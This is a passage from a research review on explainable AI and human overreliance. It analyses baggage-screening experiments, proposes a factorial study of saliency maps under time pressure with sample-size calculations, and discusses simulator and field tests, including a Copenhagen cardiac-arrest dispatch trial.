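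The pooled comparison also has no group without explanations, so it can't show whether saliency maps reduced overreliance or similar examples increased it. The comparison among the 121 people includes one. Over the whole session, people agreed with the AI more often when they saw similar examples than when they saw no explanation (p = 0.004), while saliency maps made no detectable difference (p = 0.496). These effects did not differ detectably between periods when the AI was right and periods when it was wrong (p = 0.203). So the experiment gives some evidence that similar examples make people more likely to agree with the AI, but no clear evidence that saliency maps protect them from its errors.

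Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with no explanations and those with saliency maps (p = 0.090) or similar examples (p = 0.404). Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as nearly identical, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. About 40 people in each of the three groups judged three bags that the AI got wrong, or about 120 decisions per group. If people were right on 85% of these, a difference of nine percentage points between two groups could be due to chance. And because the AI was right on the other 36 bags, an explanation that exposed every error could have raised overall accuracy by at most eight points.

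### False alarms and misses

People may treat an AI's alarms and its "clear" verdicts differently, so human-factors researchers sometimes reserve "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for taking no action when there is no alarm. For example, a screener could comply with nearly every alarm and still search "clear" bags carefully.

Wang and colleagues found several differences between participants who met false alarms and those who met misses.

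| Result | Which error led to more of it | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the bag during the errors | False alarms | 3.4 (2.3 to 5.1) |
| Requesting an explanation during the errors | False alarms | 30 (12 to 78) |
| Agreeing with the AI after the errors | Misses | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| Rating the AI as having integrity | Misses | 4.5 (1.5 to 13.6) |

The difference in later agreement is small, since an odds ratio of 1.2 would raise agreement from 90% to about 92%. The trust ratings are more surprising, because participants also rated the AI that missed prohibited items as less harmful than the one that raised false alarms, although a miss can do far more damage.

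Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures made the false alarms more noticeable and so drew attention to the AI's limitations. That is plausible, but false alarms came with pictures and misses with a sentence, so the effects of the error and the explanation are hard to separate. The researchers also suggest that people may have opened more bags after false alarms because an alarm prompts people to act. Someone who can plainly see a gun that the AI missed has little reason to open the bag. The large difference in requests may mean only that participants had learned that a "clear" verdict came with an uninformative sentence. Comparing the two groups without explanations could help separate these causes, because one saw false alarms and the other saw misses, but with about 20 people in each, the comparison could reveal only a large difference.

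Prohibited items were also far more common than at a checkpoint. Of the bags that the AI judged correctly, two thirds held one, which makes an alarm much more believable. Suppose software gives the right verdict on 85% of bags with a prohibited item and 85% of bags without one. If two thirds of all bags held a prohibited item, about 92% of its alarms would be correct, but if only one bag in 100 did, about 5% would be.

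| Share of bags with a prohibited item | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a "clear" verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 92% | 74% |
| 2% | 10% | 99.6% |

In the experiment, participants would have good reason to believe an alarm and doubt a "clear" verdict. At a checkpoint where 2% of bags hold a prohibited item, nine in ten alarms from the same software would be false. How a participant reacts to three false alarms in a row is weak evidence of how a screener who deals with them all day would react.

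### Explanations on request

People who could request explanations were more likely than people who saw one with every verdict to give higher ratings for confidence in the AI (odds ratio 2.9), trust in it (3.0) and its dependability (3.8). Wang and colleagues suggest that constant explanations may have overloaded people or made them more aware of the AI's flaws, but they did not measure workload.

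These ratings are less certain than the odds ratios suggest. The confidence interval for trust runs from 1.2 to 7.4. The researchers ran 36 tests, one for each combination of 12 questionnaire items and three factors, and about two of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They also excluded eight of the 79 people in the on-request groups for requesting too few explanations, and those eight may have viewed the AI differently.

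Despite the higher ratings, the way explanations appeared had no detectable effect on agreement (p = 0.928) or accuracy (p = 0.306). But when the AI erred, people in the on-request groups opened more bags than people who always saw explanations (odds ratio 1.7). The on-request groups seem to have trusted the AI more overall without becoming less willing to check it.

Experiments with the vehicle task also suggest that control over explanations affects opinions more than decisions. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people could ask for the detailed display and did so on 43% of missions. They trusted the aid more than when they always had the simple display, but no more than when they always had the detailed one, and their decisions were no more accurate than with either. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a study in which some people could request details and others had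 to step through all of them in a fixed order. Those who could choose requested details on 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than the others, but their accuracy was similar.

### Why trust ended higher than it began

Participants rated the AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning on 11 of the 12 questionnaire items. Their ratings of whether it behaved in an underhanded manner did not change significantly. Among the 121 people, those who saw explanations and those who saw none did not differ significantly on any item, so explanations probably didn't cause the general rise.

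The order of the bags can explain it. Under the simple rule for trust, if trust starts at 0.5 and a person reacts three times as strongly to failures as to successes (a = 0.1, b = 0.3), trust rises to 0.86 over the first 12 bags, falls to 0.29 after three errors and reaches 0.94 after 24 more correct verdicts. If the same three errors had come last, trust would have ended at 0.34. A questionnaire at the end of the session therefore mostly measures the effect of the last 24 verdicts, and the experiment did not include one right after the errors.

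Some of the increase was also justified. Wang and colleagues had told participants that the AI was 84.7% accurate, but it was right on 36 of the 39 bags, or 92%. Participants who noticed had good reason to trust it more. The researchers point out that repairing trust may be harmful when an AI is prone to errors.

### How much pressure participants were under

Participants had 30 minutes for 39 bags, or 46 seconds per bag, over ten times as long as a screener has at a busy checkpoint. The whole session, including the tutorial, practice and questionnaires, took an average of 29 minutes, so the typical participant finished the bags with time to spare. The time limit may still have made people hurry, since they did not know how many bags remained. But everyone had the same limit, so the experiment can't show how time pressure changed their use of explanations. The baggage experiment by Rieger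 and Manzey that Salatino and colleagues describe did compare two limits, both under ten seconds per image.

The 10-second delay for opening a bag was a clever way to make participants weigh checking against lost earnings. Someone who spends 40 seconds on each bag and is right 90% of the time earns about 3.4 cents every 10 seconds. Opening a bag secures a 15-cent bonus that might otherwise be lost, so it is worthwhile if the chance of being wrong is above about 23%. This calculation assumes that participants run out of time before they run out of bags. A participant with time to spare loses only 10 seconds per bag, and could open all 39 in an extra six and a half minutes.

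Explanations had no detectable effect on how often people opened bags (p = 0.302). In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, where checking cost money, people who saw more of the aid's reasoning checked less. The results may differ because opening a bag gave a definite answer and had little downside, but the tasks and displays also differed.

The stakes consisted of the airport-checkpoint story and the 15-cent bonus. A participant who followed the AI in all three of its errors lost 45 cents in bonuses. Missing a gun cost the same as flagging a harmless bag, so participants had no financial reason to be more careful about the more dangerous mistake. Since everyone had the same story and bonus, the experiment can't show whether higher stakes would have made people study the explanations more closely.

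Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the AI errors in their experiment were unusual. A real AI is more likely to fail on difficult images, where people may not notice the failure or may forgive it more easily. They also warn that 12 correct verdicts at the start may have made participants too confident in the AI, and that other error rates or mixtures of errors could have different effects. Other researchers have varied reliability directly. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compares kinds of alarm at several levels of reliability in subway screening, and *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* examines whether showing an aid's reasoning helps people cope when its reliability changes.

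The participants were novices who had been given a short tutorial. Wang and colleagues expect trained officers to be more sceptical of AI advice and to react differently to misses, and have begun a field study with officers from the US Transportation Security Administration. *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 33 working screeners were randomly assigned to receive either basic or detailed information about detection software.

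### How the closest experiments compare

Three other experiments come close to combining the same conditions, but each leaves a different gap. Swaroop and colleagues varied time pressure but always showed the advice and its explanation together. Haduong and Smith varied the explanation, the time limit and the penalty, but never applied the time limit and the penalty to the same reviews. In both experiments, participants got no feedback after the practice items, so they may not have noticed many of the AI's errors. Tatasciore and Loft tested each amount of explanation under each time limit, which gives the clearest evidence on how those two interact, but they did not vary the stakes or the error rate.

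None of the four experiments varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show whether an explanation that helps hurried people use a fairly reliable AI would still help them use one that often fails.

| Experiment | Explanation | Time limit | Stakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Varied (none, saliency map or similar examples) | Fixed (30 minutes for all bags) | Fixed (a story and 15 cents per correct answer) | Fixed (3 of 39), with the kind of error varied |
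| Swaroop and colleagues | Fixed (always shown with the advice) | Varied (timers or none) | Fixed (a story and $3 for the top performer) | Fixed (20% wrong and 20% merely acceptable) |
| Haduong and Smith | Varied (none, highlighted words or written reasons) | Varied (30 seconds or none) | Varied (80-cent loss per error or none) | Fixed (half wrong) |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Varied (less or more of the aid's reasoning) | Varied (12 or 25 seconds) | Not varied | Not varied |

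## A laboratory experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could close most of these gaps with a baggage-screening task in which they vary the explanation, the time limit and the AI's error rate separately. In this design, an AI judges whether each X-ray image shows a prohibited item, and the participant decides whether to search the bag. Participants are lay people recruited online and randomly assigned to groups, and they lose money for every mistake. The figures in the design are invented unless they come from a named study.

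### Whether pressure changes the benefit

An explanation's benefit is the amount by which it lowers overreliance. Time pressure may shrink, remove or reverse that benefit. Statisticians call any such change an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on another.

interaction = (fall in overreliance due to the explanation, loose limit) − (fall in overreliance due to the explanation, tight limit)

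The table shows three possible results. In all of them, the explanation lowers overreliance from 50% to 40% when people have plenty of time.

| What happens to the benefit | Overreliance under the tight limit, without → with the explanation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| It shrinks | 60% → 55% | 5 points |
| It vanishes | 60% → 60% | 10 points |
| It reverses | 60% → 70% | 20 points |

In the first row, the explanation still helps hurried people, who accept 55% of wrong verdicts with it and 60% without it. An experimenter who tested only people with explanations would see overreliance rise from 40% to 55% under time pressure, and might conclude that the explanation had stopped working.

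Researchers also have to choose in advance whether to measure the benefit of explanations in percentage points or as an odds ratio. An explanation that cuts the odds of accepting a wrong verdict by a third lowers overreliance from 50% to 40%, or from 20% to 14%, so the same odds ratio can mean a drop of 10 percentage points or about 6. Percentage points are the better choice here because they translate directly into the number of wrong verdicts that people accept.

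### Eight core groups

The core of the experiment has eight groups, one for each combination of display (the verdict alone or with a saliency map), time limit (tight or loose) and error rate (10% or 30%). Under a tight limit, a map is more likely to help than a written explanation, since Spillner and colleagues found that people took about half as long to weigh highlighting as they did to weigh text.

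Each person has the same display throughout, because people who had learned from the maps which objects confuse the AI would use that knowledge on bags shown without maps too. Researchers could recruit fewer people by giving everyone maps on half of the bags and comparing each person with themselves. In the simulations in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a mixed design of this kind increased the chance of detecting an interaction by 75%.

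Mixing displays could even create a false interaction. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people without timers overrelied more on advice shown before they answered if it appeared on only some puzzles. That difference disappeared with timers. If maps had the same effect, researchers who showed them only occasionally could mistake it for a change in the maps' usefulness under time pressure. Researchers should also keep each person in the same time condition throughout, because people who get used to hurrying keep doing it after the timer is removed.

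The experiment needs to test the AI at two error rates because the same change in behaviour can help at one and do harm at the other. For example, a map might make people more sceptical, so that they accept ten fewer of every hundred wrong verdicts but reject two more of every hundred correct ones.

| In 100 bags | AI wrong on 10% | AI wrong on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Additional wrong verdicts caught | 1.0 | 3.0 |
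| Additional correct verdicts rejected | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Change in total mistakes | +0.8 | −1.6 |

People may also examine explanations more carefully when they expect errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites an experiment by Gegoff and others in which participants learned how reliable an aid was before each set of decisions. Showing more of the aid's reasoning helped them reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable.

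### A time limit for each person

The same time limit can put different pressure on different people. If everyone had eight seconds per bag, a person who normally takes eight would feel little pressure, while a person who normally takes 14 would have 43% less time than usual.

Researchers should therefore time each participant first. After 20 practice bags, each participant judges 20 more without a time limit, and their median time on these determines their limit for the main task.

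| Person's median time | Tight limit (60% of the median) | Loose limit (twice the median) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 4.8 s | 16 s |
| 14 s | 8.4 s | 28 s |

Under the tight limit, both people get 60% of the time they need. Participants have to practice before they are timed, because people speed up as they learn and a limit based on their earliest attempts would soon stop being tight. They also shouldn't know what the timing is for, or some will work slowly to get a longer limit.

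During the timing, everyone sees the AI's verdict but no map. If maps were shown, participants who studied them slowly would get a longer limit, which would offset some of the extra time that maps take. The 20 bags should include hard ones, because these slow people down on both their first choice and their second. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people took 26% longer over the second choice for each doubling of the time they took over the first.

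When time runs out, the image, verdict and map disappear and the participant must answer at once, so researchers don't have to decide how to count unanswered bags. People with the loose limit may still hurry to leave sooner, but a minimum session length would remove that incentive. After every 20 bags, participants rate how rushed they felt, which shows whether the two limits produced different levels of pressure. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that physical signs of stress might predict poor decisions more reliably, but researchers would need participants in a laboratory to measure them well.

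### When the AI errs, and which errors people notice

Each participant judges 100 bags in five blocks of 20, and half of the bags hold a prohibited item. At the low error rate, the AI misses five items and raises five false alarms. At the high error rate, it makes 15 of each error. Because misses and false alarms are equally common, an alarm is as likely to be right as a "clear" verdict, and participants have no reason to trust one more than the other.

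Participants in the high-error and low-error groups all see the same ten wrong verdicts, five misses and five false alarms. The high-error groups also see 20 more wrong verdicts, while the low-error groups see correct verdicts on 20 other bags of similar difficulty. The main comparisons use only the ten shared errors, so that the effect of harder bags in one group isn't mistaken for an effect of the error rate.

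But results from ten bags might not apply to other bags. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) dealt with a similar problem by mixing shared and randomly chosen questions. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had solved eight difficult exam questions correctly, and half of its solutions were wrong. Four questions were the same for everyone, and four came at random from a larger collection. For the baggage task, researchers could prepare 20 sets of ten wrong verdicts and use each set equally often in every group.

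Each block contains two of the shared errors at random positions, but the first few verdicts of the session are always correct. Swaroop and colleagues made their AI's first two recommendations correct because earlier research had found that a bad start can leave people distrustful. Spreading the errors out simulates an AI that is steadily unreliable, whereas the three consecutive errors in Wang and colleagues' experiment resembled a sudden breakdown.

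To vary which errors people notice, the software shows a message after half of the participant's answers, chosen at random, revealing what the bag contained. The message appears as often after correct verdicts as after wrong ones, so its appearance doesn't indicate an error. On average, the software reveals five of the ten shared errors to each person. Some people will notice others without help, but the software randomly selects which errors to reveal, so any average difference in what people do next comes from the message.

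Researchers can then compare how often people reject the AI's next few correct verdicts after a revealed error and after an unrevealed one. Suppose people without maps reject 15% of those verdicts after a revealed error and 8% after an unrevealed one, while people with maps reject 8% in both cases. The maps would then have prevented an excessive reaction to revealed errors. If people with maps also accepted more of the AI's next wrong verdicts than people without them, the maps would have preserved unwarranted trust in the AI.

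### A penalty that keeps the advice useful

Participants start with a bonus of $6. They lose 20 cents for every prohibited item they let through and 10 cents for every harmless bag they search. Letting a prohibited item through costs more because it is the more dangerous mistake, but the penalty must be small enough that following the AI is still better than searching every bag. Searching all 100 bags costs $5, because 50 of them are harmless, while following the AI at the high error rate costs $4.50. If a miss cost 50 cents, following the AI would cost $9, and participants would do better to search everything. They would then reject "clear" verdicts for a reason unrelated to the explanation.

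Since every group has the same penalties, this design doesn't test whether higher stakes change the use of explanations. Researchers could add that test without recruiting more people by labelling half of the bags "high risk" and doubling both penalties for them. Loft's team labelled vehicle missions similarly. But each person would then encounter only five shared errors at each level of risk, making the comparison less precise.

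### Maps, placebos and confidence labels

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, false alarms came with pictures and misses came with a sentence. In this experiment, every verdict comes with a map that colours the object that triggered the alarm or, if the verdict is "clear", the object that came closest to triggering one. In a pilot study without time limits, some people judge the bags with the maps and others without. The researchers then select bags on which the maps improve the detection of misses and of false alarms by the same amount. Any remaining difference between the two kinds of error can't be due to better maps for one of them.

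Three further kinds of group would show why a map helps or fails to help.

| Display | Comparison | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and placebo map | With the real map | The information in the map |
| Verdict and confidence label | With the real map | Whether a reason does more than a simple warning |
| No AI | With the verdict alone | How often people make the AI's mistakes by themselves |

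Comparing the placebo with the verdict alone would also show the effect of simply having more to look at, which can be large. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by ten percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by seven. Without the random highlighting, readers could have credited the entire gain to the AI's reasons.

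The placebo map should colour the largest dense object in every bag, whatever the AI's verdict. Such a map would look sensible and take time to examine, but give little information about whether the AI is right. A randomly placed patch would be a poor placebo, because colour on a strap or a shoe looks like evidence that the AI is wrong.

The experiment would need this control even if it asked participants which display they preferred. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim US retirement benefits. One group got useful explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and a third got none. The two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied, but the one with useful explanations made smaller errors on a later test.

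The confidence label is either "somewhat confident" or "highly confident" and takes a fraction of a second to read. For a fair comparison, it should distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as the maps do. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each made 200 decisions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. A similar label did not improve their decisions overall. When it showed lower confidence, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. A fuller display of the aid's reasoning did improve their decisions, but they had up to 25 seconds per decision. With five seconds per bag, the label might do better than the map.

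### How many people the experiment needs

The exam-question study by Palod and colleagues illustrates the problem with small groups. They conclude that only arguments for and against the AI's answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's figures imply that people accepted 53% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 47% when they also saw arguments on both sides. Each group made fewer than 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the margin of error on that six-point difference is at least 14 points.

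The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of wrong-advice decisions that each group needs:

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the overreliance rates without and with the explanation. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 384 decisions per group.

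That number assumes that every decision is independent of the others. But some of Swaroop and colleagues' participants consistently overrelied more than others, so ten decisions by one person tell researchers less than single decisions by ten people. The usual correction multiplies the total by

1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation between one person's decisions

With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group then needs about 1,075 decisions (384 × 2.8), or 108 people.

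The correlation is a guess that researchers should check in a pilot study. If it is 0.4, they would need 177 people per group. Giving each person more wrong verdicts does little to reduce the number of people needed. With 30 wrong verdicts per person and a correlation of 0.2, each group would still need 87 people, which is one reason to use only the ten shared errors in the main comparison.

Detecting an interaction takes more people because an interaction is a difference between two differences, and each of the four percentages adds uncertainty. For a ten-point interaction, the number needed doubles to about 215 people for each combination of display and time limit. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reports the same doubling when a second factor eliminates an effect, and a further doubling if the factor removes only 70% of it. Halving the size of an interaction quadruples the sample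 needed to detect it.

| Effect of the tight limit | Interaction | People per combination of display and time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit reverses | 20 points | about 50 |
| The benefit vanishes | 10 points | about 215 |
| The benefit shrinks by half | 5 points | about 860 |

Splitting the 215 people per combination between the two error rates puts 108 in each of the eight core groups, or 864 in total. Adding eight groups for placebo maps and confidence labels, and two half-sized groups without AI, would bring the total to 1,836. That is large but feasible online, since Marcoccia and colleagues tested 3,132 people.

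The calculation also assumes equal groups, a similar correlation in each and no further uncertainty from the choice of bags. Researchers can account for that uncertainty with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of the conditions and the variation among people and among bags.

Even 1,836 people would be too few to test precisely whether the error rate changes how time pressure affects the map's benefit. That test compares two interactions, and with 108 people per group, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of 20 points or more between them. They should describe the result as exploratory and name the interaction between map and time limit as the main test.

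Smaller experiments can miss an interaction or exaggerate its size. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers a study with 80% power to detect an average effect. Its power to detect an interaction half that size is only 10%. When such studies do find a significant interaction, they report, on average, more than three times its true size. Low power is common in psychology. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies and found a median power of 18% for interactions of typical size.

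Researchers can also wrongly conclude that there is an interaction if they test the map's effect under each time limit separately. Suppose the map lowers overreliance by a statistically significant ten points under the loose limit and by a nonsignificant four points under the tight limit. With 215 people per combination, the six-point difference between those effects has a margin of error of seven points, so it could be due to chance. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies seem to have found interactions.

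### What to measure

Overreliance on the ten shared errors is the main outcome. Researchers should report underreliance separately, because a map that makes people reject all the AI's advice would score well on overreliance alone. They should also calculate the money each participant loses, since people with the same accuracy can lose different amounts. If two participants are each right on 80 bags, one who lets through 12 prohibited items and searches 8 harmless bags loses $3.20, while one who lets through 8 and searches 12 loses $2.80.

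Decision time starts when the image appears, so it includes all the time the explanation takes, unlike in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues.

The software displays the map only while the participant holds down a key, so it records whether people use it. Suppose people open the map on 80% of bags under the loose time limit and 30% under the tight one, and its benefit falls from ten points to four. The drop in use could explain that change, since a benefit proportional to use would fall to 10 × 30 ÷ 80 = 3.75 points. A quicker way to open the map, or a reminder to do so, might then restore the benefit. If people opened it equally often under both limits and the benefit still fell, they probably lacked the time to interpret it, and a simpler map would be a better remedy.

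The main analysis should still include everyone who had access to the map, even those who never opened it. People who choose to open it may already be more careful, so comparing only them with people who had no map could exaggerate the map's benefit.

After each block, participants estimate how many of the AI's next 20 verdicts will be right. This estimate can be compared directly with the AI's actual reliability, unlike a trust rating from 1 to 7. At the high error rate, about 14 of every 20 verdicts are right, so an estimate of 18 means the person trusts the AI too much. Five estimates per person would also show how trust changes during the session.

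### The most an explanation could add

An explanatory map may fail to improve decisions because the map is bad or because the decisions had little room to improve. Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* gives this ambiguity as a reason to calculate how much an explanation could help before testing it on people. Guo and colleagues propose a method from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome occurs and always makes the best use of the available information.

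Three quantities matter in this method:

- The theoretic value is the improvement in the ideal decision-maker's score from seeing each case, compared with knowing only the overall rates.
- The human-complementary value is the part of the possible improvement that people's own decisions don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is the improvement that real people show when they get the explanation.

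A computer produces a saliency map from the image and the AI's verdict, so the map adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who already uses all the useful information in both. It can help only people who miss some of that information. People in a hurry miss more, so the map has more room to help them, but they also have less time to look at it. Time pressure could therefore increase or reduce the map's benefit.

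Researchers can also calculate how much a map could help someone who can't judge the images at all. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the coloured patch looks odd with 80% of wrong verdicts and 10% of correct ones. Because a miss is twice as bad as a needless search, it is best to search any bag with more than a one-in-three chance of holding a prohibited item.

At the low error rate, a "clear" verdict with an odd patch leaves a 47% chance that the bag holds something, and an alarm with an odd patch leaves a 53% chance, so the person should search the bag in both cases. At the high error rate, the chances are 77% and 23%, so the person should overrule the AI in both cases, searching the bag it cleared and passing the bag it flagged.

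| Loss per 100 bags | AI wrong on 10% | AI wrong on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Always following the AI | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| Making the best use of the odd patches | $1.15 | $1.95 |
| Most that the patches alone could save | $0.35 | $2.55 |

If real participants saved 30 cents with the map, that would be most of the possible saving at the low error rate but only about an eighth at the high one. Participants who can judge the images might save more, because a patch can also draw their attention to an object they would have overlooked.

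Guo and colleagues applied their method to a second experiment, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no useful information to what people's decisions captured, and they changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points in either direction. Applying the method beforehand would have shown that the task was a poor test of explanations.

### Which results would count for and against explanations

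Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, criticise XAI researchers for making too few claims that evidence could refute. To avoid this, the researchers running this experiment should publish their criteria before collecting data. They might decide, for example, that a five-point fall in overreliance is the smallest benefit worth having. With 215 people per combination, the margin of error for the map's benefit under each time limit would be about five points.

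| Result under the tight limit | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The real map lowers overreliance more than the placebo does, and people lose less money | Explanations help hurried people catch errors |
| The real map and the placebo lower overreliance equally | An extra display makes people more careful, whatever it contains |
| Overreliance falls but people lose more money | The map makes people reject too much correct advice |
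| The confidence label saves as much money as the map | A quick warning is enough |
| The real map raises overreliance | The map makes wrong verdicts more persuasive |
| The margin of error rules out a benefit of five points, although the benchmark left room for one | The map fails at this task under pressure |

The last row requires more than a non-significant effect. If the estimated benefit is three points with a margin of error of five, the true effect could be anything from a small harm to a useful improvement.

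In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) show how to distinguish evidence of no effect from an inconclusive result, though they used language models in place of human participants. They decided in advance to treat odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20 as no practical effect. In one comparison, written explanations of an energy forecast made no significant difference to accuracy, but only 35% of the plausible values fell inside that range, too few to show that the explanations had no practical effect.

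The loose-limit groups are needed to interpret a failure under pressure. If the map helps people who have time but not people in a hurry, an employer could allow more time or look for a display that people can read faster. If it helps neither group, more time won't solve the problem.

### Whether results from lay people are worth having

This experiment differs greatly from a real checkpoint. The participants are novices, half of the bags hold a prohibited item, and a missed knife costs 20 cents. The design includes the baseline and placebo that Pičulin and colleagues found missing from most user studies, but it shares the lack of realism they criticise.

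However, the artificial features are the same in every group, so they can't by themselves create a difference between people with real maps and people with placebos, though they can change its size. A trained screener knows what a folded umbrella looks like on an X-ray and may learn more than a novice from a patch of colour on its frame. Confidence could also matter, since Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. A map that doesn't help novices might therefore help screeners, or the reverse.

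Time pressure may at least push lay people and professionals in the same direction, since it did so for the puzzle-solvers who saw advice first and for the pathologists. But neither result shows whether lay people and professionals would use an explanation in the same way.

The strongest reason to begin with lay people is that the full experiment needs a large sample. An experiment with 40 screeners could not test 18 groups, but it could test one or two comparisons if the results from lay people had shown which were worth testing. For example, if lay people gained as much from a confidence label as from a map, it would be most useful to compare those two displays with screeners under a tight time limit.

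## Tests with professionals in simulators and at work

It would be wrong to test doctors by giving them false advice about real patients. Researchers can instead plant errors in a simulator, or study real work and wait for the AI to err. In a simulator, they can choose the errors and time limits without harming anyone, but participants don't face the consequences they would at work.

### Planted errors in a simulator

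High-fidelity simulations copy a workplace closely enough for professionals to follow their usual routine. The intensive-care experiment, for example, included a mannequin and a nurse. The AI's advice in these simulations is often scripted. Researchers controlled it themselves in 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, as Mastrianni and colleagues did in their trauma experiment.

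Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, propose that human operators play the part of several AI systems that aren't ready yet, so that researchers can compare displays before testing them in settings such as search and rescue. They consider written explanations and saliency maps too demanding for such work, and favour cues that a rescuer can take in at a glance, such as a border that changes colour when a source becomes less reliable.

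The planted errors should vary in difficulty, because an explanation can help most with errors that fall between the obvious, such as ten times the right dose, and the hard to spot, such as a dose that is 10% too high.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators handle several computer tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of the work. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons raised the aviators' workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving the reasons out by default and showing them on demand or in selected phases of a flight. But the extra workload might still be worthwhile if the reasons exposed dangerous errors.

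Debriefing participants helps to explain the results. A physician who accepted a wrong dose may have missed the error, noticed it but deferred to the AI, or run out of time. A clearer explanation might help a physician who missed the error, but one who deferred may need permission to overrule the AI, and one who ran out of time needs more time. Before revealing the errors, researchers should ask participants which recommendations they doubted, because people who know the answer may remember doubts they never had.

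Simulation can show whether an explanation lets professionals catch a particular error in the seconds available, but not how often they would catch it at work, because in a simulator they know that no lives are at risk and they probably expect a trick.

### Running the AI silently

In silent running, the AI processes real cases while researchers record its output and hide it from staff. This shows how often the AI errs at that site and what staff decide without it.

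Silent running also exposes faults that researchers can fix before anyone relies on the AI. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes silent running before a hospital trial called PRECISE, whose algorithm sorted patients into four groups. The researchers checked 25 patients and found four with missing vital signs, which the records system had replaced with zeros. The algorithm had classified those patients anyway. After a correction, it classified another 25 correctly. A list of influential factors might have exposed the same fault, since any clinician would question a heart rate of zero, but removing the fault first was safer.

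Researchers can also test the explanations during this period by saving each one and later asking experts, with no time limit, to judge which verdicts were wrong. If the experts do no better with the explanations than without them, hurried staff are unlikely to benefit.

Running an AI silently can also show how much time staff would have for an explanation. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and warned dispatchers of suspected cardiac arrests (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). On half of the suspected calls, they recorded the warning but hid it from dispatchers, who recognised the arrest by themselves about 22 seconds later on average. If dispatchers had spent 20 seconds reading an explanation before acting on the warning, it would have saved them only about two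 seconds.

Researchers can't measure reliance by running the AI silently, because staff don't see its output. Silent running also withholds some correct warnings from staff. Copenhagen dispatchers missed 32 cardiac arrests that the software had detected but not announced to them. Researchers can justify withholding these warnings only while they don't know whether the warnings do more good than harm.

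### What happened when dispatchers saw the alerts

The Copenhagen experiment was a randomised trial with emergency dispatchers. Seconds matter in their work because a dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to start resuscitation. The software estimated the probability of an arrest every second and displayed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen once that probability passed a threshold. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

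| Confirmed cardiac arrests | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 336 | 318 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.70 min | 1.71 min |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests even though the alert was on their screen. Jackson and colleagues cite other real deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, so patients did no better.

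The trial is weaker evidence against the alerts than it may seem. Blomberg and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the arrests without seeing an alert, leaving room for an improvement of only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the alerts runs from two points worse to seven points better, and seven points would be most of the possible gain. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without visible alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts what to listen for on the other calls.

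Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, because more than four in five were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and led to 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest identified.

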